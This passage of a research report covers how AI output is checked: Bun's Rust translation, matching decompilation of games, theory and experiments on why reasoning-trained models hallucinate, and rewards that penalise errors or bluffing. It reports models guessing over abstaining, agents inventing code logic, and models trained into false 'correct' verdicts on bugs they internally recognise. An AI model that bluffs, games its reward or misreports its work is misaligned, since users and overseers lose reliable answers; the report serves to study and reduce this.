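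The translation nevertheless introduced 19 known faults, about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, all of which have since been fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust removes certain checks from the version that users receive, and in this line it also removed a step that the program needed. The version that developers use for debugging worked correctly.

Another fault came from a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A million checks had missed these faults. Automated testing later ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on generated inputs and led to about 15 more fixes.

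The new version was soon in wide use. According to Sumner, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on it since June 17. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in an installed copy of Claude Code, which contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet been publicly released.

### Rebuilding games from the finished program

People who reconstruct the source code of old video games have a still stronger check. In "matching decompilation", they try to write code that the game's original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes as the published game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this gives an AI agent a clear pass or fail, so it can work for hours without supervision. Volunteers used to spend hours adjusting a single function until it matched.

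A match proves more than a passed test, because identical machine code behaves identically on every input. But two pieces of code can do the same thing and still compile to different bytes, so this check sometimes rejects right answers, though it does not accept wrong ones. Code that matches also reproduces any bugs in the original game.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) is a programmer's account of using AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter, at first without such a check. Three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. After a month, they had covered about 80% of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read. However, much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic, left out other parts and replaced quick memory lookups with far slower ones.

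The reviewing agent could compare the new code with the original game, but it had no exact definition of a correct result, and some differences were acceptable because the team also wanted to modernise the game. When a code comment gave a reason for a difference, the reviewer tended to accept it without checking. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of the functions matched byte for byte by the end. Some of the other 17% may still behave correctly.

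Both projects had advantages that new software projects lack. TechSpot points out that many of the recently completed game projects build on five or six years of volunteer work, and Bun's developers had spent years writing its tests. Both also had an existing program that defined what the new code should do. A programmer designing a new feature has to decide that first, and can't get the answer from a checker.

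### Defects in human code

Expert programmers also make many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, although people wrote them as the answer key and most are only a few lines long. A model that solved 95% of these problems correctly would have a lower error rate than the answer key.

Bun allows a rough comparison on a larger scale. Sumner wrote its first version before language models could help. The translation to Rust introduced 19 bugs, and the Rust version fixes 128 that are still present in the last Zig release. But the 128 include bugs fixed during two months of work after the translation, and Rust prevents some of the old memory errors regardless of who writes the code. Users also had years to find bugs in the Zig version but only weeks to find them in the Rust version.

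Comparing defects in ordinary AI-written and human-written changes is harder still, because programmers choose which tasks to give a model and often correct its code before anyone else sees it. A fair study would randomly assign changes to models or to programmers who know the project, hide each change's author from the reviewers, and count the bugs that appear over the following months. The contests come closest to this design, but they don't count bugs found after a program passes its tests.

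## Did training for reasoning raise the rate of false factual claims, and why?

Reasoning models are trained on mathematics, code and other tasks that a program can check, but people also ask them about birthdays, books and historical events. In 2025, several groups reported that these models made more false claims about such facts than similar models without reasoning training. The best-controlled studies found that RLVR makes a model less willing to say that it doesn't know. It is less clear whether the training also makes factual answers worse in other ways. Base models already invent facts before this training, so pretraining is part of the explanation.

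### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026, developed from their 2025 preprint) that a base model can be expected to state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They compared the model's task of writing a statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged come from the training text, and the other half are random plausible falsehoods.

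Any language model can act as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. With V as the number of valid statements, the theorem is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Pretraining keeps it small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

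The factor of 2 arises because falsehoods make up only half of the judging test. A falsehood that the rule wrongly accepts has probability 1/(2E) of appearing in that test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/E. The rule can also wrongly reject true statements. If δ is small, the model and the training text give the rejected statements about the same total probability. Few of these statements are true, so most of the probability the model gives them falls on falsehoods.

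Suppose the training text contains no information about someone's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. This is correct for the false dates and wrong for the true one, an error rate of 50% in judging. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate in writing of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

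A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model gives all its probability to a response that the training text uses only some of the time, which makes δ so large that the minimum drops below zero. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable. A model can avoid it by abstaining more often than abstentions occur in its training text, and training after pretraining can teach it to do so.

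### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are for people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, there is about a 20 million in 100 million, or 20%, chance that the next birthday to come up is missing from the text. The model has to guess those birthdays, and nearly all its guesses are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

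The facts that appear once are mainly a measure of how many others are missing. The model may remember some of them perfectly well.

The full result includes corrections. If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N the number of examples and E the number of wrong answers to each question, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

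For the birthdays above, with δ at zero, this gives a minimum of 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With only a million examples and the same share of single mentions, the minimum would be about 8%. So "at least 20%" is an approximation that holds for very large training sets.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way and is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training text has no errors and that people ask about topics in the same proportions as the text covers them. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails.

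The result fits the observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since training texts mention every capital many times. Invented book and article references are harder to explain, because most real publications also appear in several places. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so other causes can add errors. For references, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

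### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage this by giving "I don't know" no more credit than a mistake. If a test gave one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, someone who guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays at random would gain about 2.7 points and make about 997 false claims. Penalising errors removes the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

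They also showed how such scoring can discourage developers from reducing hallucination. They had models answer each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Judging from Gemini 3 Pro's scores, its wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9% of all questions. But its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have rejected the change.

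A right-or-wrong RLVR reward builds the same incentive into training.

Two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025 show how much a model's rate of false claims can depend on how often it attempts an answer. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, first without special instructions and then with the instruction that only correct answers would count.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
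|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate but made 3.7 times as many false claims. When both models were given a reason to guess, their results were nearly the same. The two models seem to have about the same knowledge and to differ mainly in how often they answer questions outside it.

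### Comparisons between finished models

The first reports on hallucination in reasoning models were mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek reported better SimpleQA results for R1, while OpenAI reported more severe hallucination in o3. Both findings can be true, because a model that guesses more often can raise both its accuracy and its rate of false claims.

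*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested longer answers, using six question sets that included requests for short biographies. A program called VeriScore split each answer into separate claims and used a language model to check them against Google search results. The share of supported claims was 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% for the reasoning model R1. It was 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B. If every unsupported claim is counted as a hallucination, the reasoning models' hallucination rates were 10 and 13 percentage points higher. These rates are per claim, and some unsupported claims may be true.

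QwQ's answers contained an average of 27.3 supported claims, compared with 21.9 for Qwen's, so QwQ may have been less accurate partly because it wrote more. That cannot explain R1's result, because its answers contained fewer supported claims than V3's. When GPT-4o judged overall quality, it still preferred R1's answers to V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's to Qwen's 68% of the time, so a reward based on such preferences might not have corrected the problem.

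Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does not train models to be factually accurate, and they reduced the problem by rewarding supported claims. However, R1 and V3 share a base model but differ in all later training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of RLVR.

Training for reasoning does not always produce a model that makes more false claims. OpenAI's o1 was more truthful than GPT-4o on all three tests that Li and Ng used (results below). Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote in an article on their preprint that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning.

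### The same model before and after training

Comparing copies of one model from different stages of training removes most of these differences. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. A typical question leaves out a necessary detail, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at a certain dose per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

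Their best-known result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from two models fine-tuned on written reasoning, so it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

Tulu 3 allowed a more direct test, because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage. For most kinds of question, abstention improved during fine-tuning and preference training, then declined after the RLVR stage. Larger Tulu 3 models showed the same pattern. When questions lacked a key detail, abstention had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning, so RLVR was not the only cause. The language model used to identify abstentions was right 88% of the time, so small differences are uncertain.

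The models often detected the problem. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers, which were usually definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one model reason for longer, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed.

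Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models themselves, so they could change one part of the training at a time. They used PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, all solvable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Refusals fell in all four models, and also on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live.

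The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The same model now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. The algorithm had not changed, so models stop abstaining because of the training problems rather than reinforcement learning itself. When every training problem has an answer, "I don't know" never earns a reward.

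The 99% may overstate the benefit. All the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model also refused factual questions that it could have answered. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%.

### Li and Ng's explanation

Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, instead attribute the increase to three causes in how models learn from a reward of 1 or 0.

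The first is noise. If a model is right with probability p, most of its answers produce no update under the simple algorithm that they analyse, and a rare success produces a large one. The size of the random variation relative to the average update is

√((1 − p)/p)

which is 1 when the model is right half the time but about 10 when it is right 1% of the time. The second is variety. To find answers that earn a reward, the model has to keep trying different ones, and many of them are false. The third is that training can get stuck on a wrong answer that the model always gives, since attempts that all fail carry no signal. *DEEPO* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that also process images.

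None of these causes fully explains a rise in false claims. Noise makes training unstable but doesn't favour falsehoods. If the model gets stuck, that explains why an error survives, but not why a new one appears. The argument from variety comes closest, but it depends on the assumption that the model must keep trying every unexplored answer. The explanation also concerns the questions used in training, whereas the reported rise was on factual questions after training mostly on mathematics and code.

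The table gives some of Li and Ng's results as the percentage of truthful or correct answers. FSPO is their proposed remedy.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
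| Qwen2.5-7B-Base after FSPO | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on every test, but o1 did better than GPT-4o. The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, are hard to interpret. HaluEval-QA requires a model to pick the correct one of two answers, so random choices would be right about 50% of the time. The model scored 11.6%, which suggests that many of its responses were incomplete or in the wrong format and that factual errors alone don't explain the score.

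During training, FSPO uses a second model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with a supplied Wikipedia passage. It makes supported sentences more probable and contradicted ones less probable, even if this goes against the reward for the final answer. Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The Qwen base model improved on all three tests of truthfulness, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%.

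These large gains are relative to a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may come simply from practice at answering questions in the required format. Li and Ng also ran plain GRPO on the same data and found that FSPO did better, but they show this only in a graph for one model on two tests. They changed the reward without separately varying noise, variety or the tendency to get stuck, so their experiment supports checking the reasoning against evidence more than it supports their account of why models hallucinate. All the models they trained had seven or eight billion parameters.

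### The order of training

The result may instead depend on which steps the training includes. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* found that models generally hallucinated less after a "cold start", meaning fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, followed by RLVR. Hallucination increased after fine-tuning on another model's reasoning without later reinforcement learning, and after reinforcement learning without a cold start. The models that hallucinated more usually had uncertainty that matched their accuracy poorly.

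This could account for part of the drop in *AbstentionBench*, where both reasoning models had only been fine-tuned. It does not explain why R1, which had a cold start and RLVR, still made more unsupported claims than V3 in long answers. The type of question may also matter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can hallucinate more on questions that need little reasoning, even as they improve on complex ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a later survey, still describes the effect of the full training sequence as debated.

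## Which rewards lower the rate of false claims, and how far has it fallen?

Models trained only on solvable problems largely stop answering "I don't know", and mixing in some unanswerable problems restores this response. But most factual questions have answers, and a given model may not be able to answer them correctly. To reduce false claims, a reward has to encourage abstaining when the model is probably wrong, but not so strongly that the model also abstains on questions it could answer.

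### How much an error should cost

Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, every guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

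The table shows how a hypothetical model would do on 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 500 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 300 and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 200, and it can identify which group each question is in.

| Penalty L | Answers only above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 675 | 325 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 655 | 145 | 200 |
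| 3 | 75% | 475 | 25 | 500 |

When the penalty rises from 0 to 1, the model gives 20 fewer right answers and 180 fewer false ones, which almost any user would accept. Raising it to 3 removes another 180 right answers and 120 false ones, which is worthwhile for someone checking drug doses but not for someone doing a crossword.

The penalty works only if the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If it were equally confident on every question, a penalty could only make it answer everything or nothing.

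Since the right penalty depends on the use, Kalai and colleagues favour an "open rubric", which means including the scoring rule in the question. Their SimpleQA results show that a model can respond to such an instruction. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when told that only right answers would count, and its extra guesses were right about 9% of the time. A penalty of little more than a tenth of a point per wrong answer would have made those guesses score worse, on average, than abstaining.

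### Rewarding abstention over error

The simplest way to put the threshold into training is a three-way reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%.

In a group of eight answers with one lucky guess, one "I don't know" and six wrong answers, the plain reward scores the abstention the same as a wrong answer. Under the three-way reward, the group's mean is −0.625 and its standard deviation is about 0.70. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention +0.90 and each wrong answer −0.54, but the lucky guess still gets the most, +2.33. Whether the model learns to abstain on a question therefore depends on how often its guesses succeed. Wei and colleagues found that abstention became more common in groups without a right answer and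 less common in groups with one.

Two small models were trained and then tested on four sets of factual questions, answering both from memory and with retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets. The two-way reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Because GRPO rescales rewards, this is equivalent to the plain reward of 1 or 0.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
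|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | none | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
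| | three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. When the models answered from memory, it raised both accuracy and error rates for both models. With the three-way reward, Llama's error rate from memory was less than a third of its rate with the two-way reward, and its accuracy was 5.7 points lower. If the two versions had learned roughly the same facts, only about 12% of the answers that the three-way version withheld would have been right.

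Fine-tuning the model to abstain worked less well. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the questions that the model never got right with "I don't know", and fine-tuned it on the relabelled data. Answering from memory, Qwen was then wrong on 11.3% of questions, slightly fewer than with the three-way reward, but it was right on only 9.8%, about half as many as with that reward.

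After training with the three-way reward, about 40% of the answers that Llama still gave from memory were wrong. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it was right on 8.2% and wrong on 16.0%. It would have scored higher there by never answering, so it must have overestimated its chances of being right.

### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention hides whether the model had a fair idea of the answer or none. A method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) instead has the model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

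c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the model has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, its true chance of being right. It is then p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

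This reward lets users choose their own confidence threshold. A doctor could ignore every answer below 95% confidence while a quiz player accepted anything above 30%, and both could use the same model. But abstaining never increases the model's expected reward, since p² is never negative. Users therefore still see false statements, and the confidence shown beside them helps only those who notice it.

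### Checking long answers

A biography may contain fifty claims, and no answer key lists them all. Chen and colleagues at Meta therefore built a reward from VeriScore, which checks an answer's claims against search results. The original program took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training. They cut this to under five seconds, mainly by sending its requests all at once.

When only the share of supported claims was rewarded, the model wrote shorter and vaguer answers, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. When detail was rewarded as well, the model added correct facts that didn't answer the question. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

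The final reward had three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

Here T is the number of claims and F the number that the search results support. The second part rewards detail, and the third depends on a language model that judges whether the answer is better than one from the untrained model. The weights λ and μ set how much these parts count.

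On the first part of the reward alone, a short answer with 9 claims, all supported, scores 0.90, and a long answer with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, scores 0.88. If λ were 0.1, the long answer would score higher, by 1.27 to 1.13, despite its five unsupported claims. The weight on detail, λ, therefore determines how many errors a fuller answer may contain, much as L does for short questions.

On six sets of questions, training with this reward lowered the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points on average. The answers contained 23% more supported claims, and a language model rated them above the original model's answers more than half the time. This is encouraging because the improvement did not come simply from giving less information. However, training and evaluation both used VeriScore, in different versions, so some of the gain could come from writing claims that VeriScore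 tends to accept.

In a separate project, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. A long answer with one false claim therefore gets the same reward as one with twenty. If each claim independently had a 99% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims would get a reward of 1 90% of the time, and an answer with 50 claims would get it 61% of the time.

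An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward. If an abstention earns b points, the threshold for answering becomes

p > (b + L) / (1 + L)

With b = 1 and no further penalty, the threshold is 100%, so under this reward alone a model should answer a question only when it is certain. The penalty for drifting from its original behaviour keeps the model answering questions. The researchers also stopped training early if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

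With those restraints, the method cut Qwen3-8B's share of wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6% on two sets of short questions where it could say "I don't know". Its accuracy did not fall much when it had to give its best guess, so the model had kept most of its knowledge and become more selective about when to answer. In long answers, the share of false claims fell by 39.3% relative to the original model, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

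Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a model using VeriScore's share of supported claims as the reward. It reduced false claims less than the all-or-nothing reward did, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% under the all-or-nothing reward. That comparison seems to have left out Meta's rewards for detail and relevance, so the drop may be weak evidence about Meta's full reward. The all-or-nothing check also misses false claims about points that the retrieved pages don't mention, because nothing in those pages contradicts them.

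### When the safe answer pays too much

Rewards for abstaining are hard to set because nobody can check whether the model knew the answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when one response earns a fixed reward without being checked and another earns a reward only if it passes a check.

Their main practical example is code review. A model reads a Python function and may call it correct, which pays b whether or not it is true. Or it may call the function buggy and supply an input on which it fails, which pays r if a program confirms the failure. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt pays only with probability p, the chance that the model's failing input works. Honest reports earn more on average if p × r is greater than b, or

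pr/b > 1

Before training, one model produced an input that exposed the bug in 73.5% of its attempts. If a confirmed bug and an unchecked "correct" each earned 1 point, trying to expose a bug would earn only 0.735 points on average, so training would teach the model to call buggy programs correct. To prevent this, a confirmed bug has to earn at least 1.36 times as many points as an unchecked "correct".

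With mathematics questions, the unchecked response is "I don't know" and the checked one is an answer. The small model in this experiment was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. If abstaining earned 0.8 points and a right answer earned 1, pr/b would be 0.88, so abstaining would earn more on average than answering, even though the model could solve most of the problems. The model could in principle abstain only on the hard questions, but an update on one question also changes its behaviour on others. Each hard question on which "I don't know" earns more makes that response more likely on the easy ones, and the model can end up abstaining on nearly everything.

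Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule under seven conditions, with models of up to about four billion parameters. Four conditions used a logic task, in which the model had to determine whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as the model giving the honest response on at most 20% of the cases that required it.

When pr/b started below 1, the outcome depended on whether it rose past 1 before bluffs displaced the honest attempts. It can do so because training on checked attempts raises p. To isolate this effect, the researchers ran a "lottery" that rewarded honest responses at random, with the same average reward at the start, but did not reward improvement. With pr/b at 0.95 on the easier logic task, the share of honest responses fell at first in all four runs with a real checker, then recovered to between 68% and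 85%. It collapsed in all four lottery runs.

Runs slightly above 1 also dipped towards bluffing before they recovered. The cause was the programs that really were correct. On those, "correct" is the right response, and reinforcing it there makes it more likely on buggy programs too. The full condition is therefore

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this pull from the correct programs and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both responses. The pull fades once the model settles on "correct" for nearly all the correct programs.

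If the reward for bug reports, r, is too large, models make the opposite error and call sound programs buggy. Reinforcing "buggy" on faulty programs makes that response more likely on sound ones, and if r is large enough, this effect outweighs the reward for calling a sound program correct. With pr/b at 2, both code models judged sound programs about as well as before training. With pr/b at 3, they called only 45% and 52% of them correct, even though false bug reports received no reward, since no input can make a correct program fail.

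As a remedy, the researchers start with a generous reward and cut it after the model's success rate has risen. On the harder logic task, this kept the model at least 67% honest at a ratio that left it at most 47% honest when used from the start. They also found that after a collapse on the easier task, a simple classifier could still identify the right response from the model's internal activity, so the model had learned to give false verdicts on cases it still represented correctly.

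These experiments involved small models and narrow tasks, and the code reward deliberately omitted tests that could have exposed the bluffs. The exact threshold also changes if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does. The reward for abstaining has to match the model's current success rate, which changes during training, because a reward that suits a strong model can train a weak one to always abstain.

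### False claims in current models

AA-Omniscience is the broadest current measure of how often leading models state falsehoods from memory. The latest version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could answer and repaired some faulty ones, so scores on v1.1 are not comparable with those on the original 6,000 questions. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

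The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. It must therefore be wrong on about 12% of the questions, with the other 9% unanswered or partly right.

The top models are different when ranked by hallucination rate, which is calculated only over the questions a model did not answer fully correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting has the lowest rate, 4%. Fable 5.2's rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

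Carbon's 4.2% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get fully right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misreports it as a share of all factual questions. Voss also reports that the rate is the lowest of any model with at least 45% accuracy. Carbon therefore failed to give a fully right answer to at most 55% of the questions, and its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of the whole test (4.2% of 55%). The table shows both models on the same scales.

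| Model | Right | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of right and wrong answers | Wrong, as share of questions not fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 13% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | at most 4.9% | 4.2% |

Fable 5.2's rate of 57% is nearly fourteen times Carbon's 4.2%, partly because these rates count only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable 5.2 has fewer of those. Across all questions, which is the comparison that matters to a user, Fable 5.2 makes at least five times as many false claims as Carbon, but it may also give many more right answers. Even if Carbon's accuracy were only 45%, Carbon would be the better choice for anyone who considers a false answer more than 3.5 times as bad as a right answer is good. If Carbon's accuracy is higher, that threshold is lower.

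Carbon's rate may depend heavily on its settings. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% at launch, up from 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The 11% figure probably comes from the high reasoning setting, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) used for its launch results. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that probably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions.

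Carbon was wrong on at most 69 of the 3,000 questions, so an answer key with 30 mistakes (1% of all questions) could account for nearly half of its apparent errors.

Progress over the past year has been fast. When the original test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that even the best models scored just above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a net score of 13 and a hallucination rate of 88%. These figures imply that it answered about 54% of the questions correctly and about 41% incorrectly. The best score on the same questions later rose to 33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44 with GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's 67 comes from the newer set, on which most models score lower, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

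Better rewards are only one possible cause of the fall in false claims. Larger models also store more facts, so they have less need to abstain, and access to a search engine helps too. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory and 55% fewer on questions that allowed a web search. Yet Gemini 3 Pro almost always guessed when it lacked the answer, so a model can become much more accurate without becoming more likely to abstain.

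The number of false claims that reach the public can rise even as models improve. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Because this is a count rather than a rate, wider use of AI and closer checking by courts could both increase it even if the error rate fell.

### Comparison with fact-checkers and other experts

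Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions closer to those the public asks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the replies by hand for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, use of current information, consistency over time and balance.

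The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. Their mistakes often involved rules that had changed, or that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several models gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom. A memory test with one fixed answer per question would miss these errors, and so would a reward based on that test. If the answer key was written before a rule changed, the model would be rewarded for giving the outdated rule.

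Full Fact's staff wrote the benchmark answers and judged the replies, so they did not compete with the chatbots, and Artificial Analysis ranks only models on AA-Omniscience. Without an expert baseline, neither test can show whether models now make fewer false claims than specialists do. No specialist could match 79% accuracy from memory across 42 topics, but specialists answer questions in one field and look up doubtful points. A fair comparison would have to let them work that way, allow them to abstain, and penalize their errors as heavily as the models' errors.

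## What happens in medicine and forecasting, where answers can be checked only in part?

In medicine and forecasting, a checker can grade some answers late or unreliably, and others not at all. A biopsy may show within a week whether a doctor was right to suspect cancer, but a doctor who blames a headache on stress may never find out, because the patient recovers or goes elsewhere. An economist who puts the chance of a recession at 30% eventually sees whether one happens, but either outcome is consistent with the estimate.

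Missing answers can distort an error rate. Suppose 1,000 patients each have an unusual mole, 50 of the moles are cancerous, and doctors biopsy 100 moles, including 40 of the cancerous ones. The biopsies reveal 60 false alarms, but the ten missed cancers stay hidden until they cause symptoms. The biopsy records therefore include no missed cancers, and a model trained on those records would learn little about the cancers that doctors overlook.

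Later events sometimes reveal the correct answer. The magazine Reason describes a Mayo Clinic model that examined old abdominal scans of people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. It detected the disease an average of 475 days before clinicians did.

### Microsoft's simulated consultations

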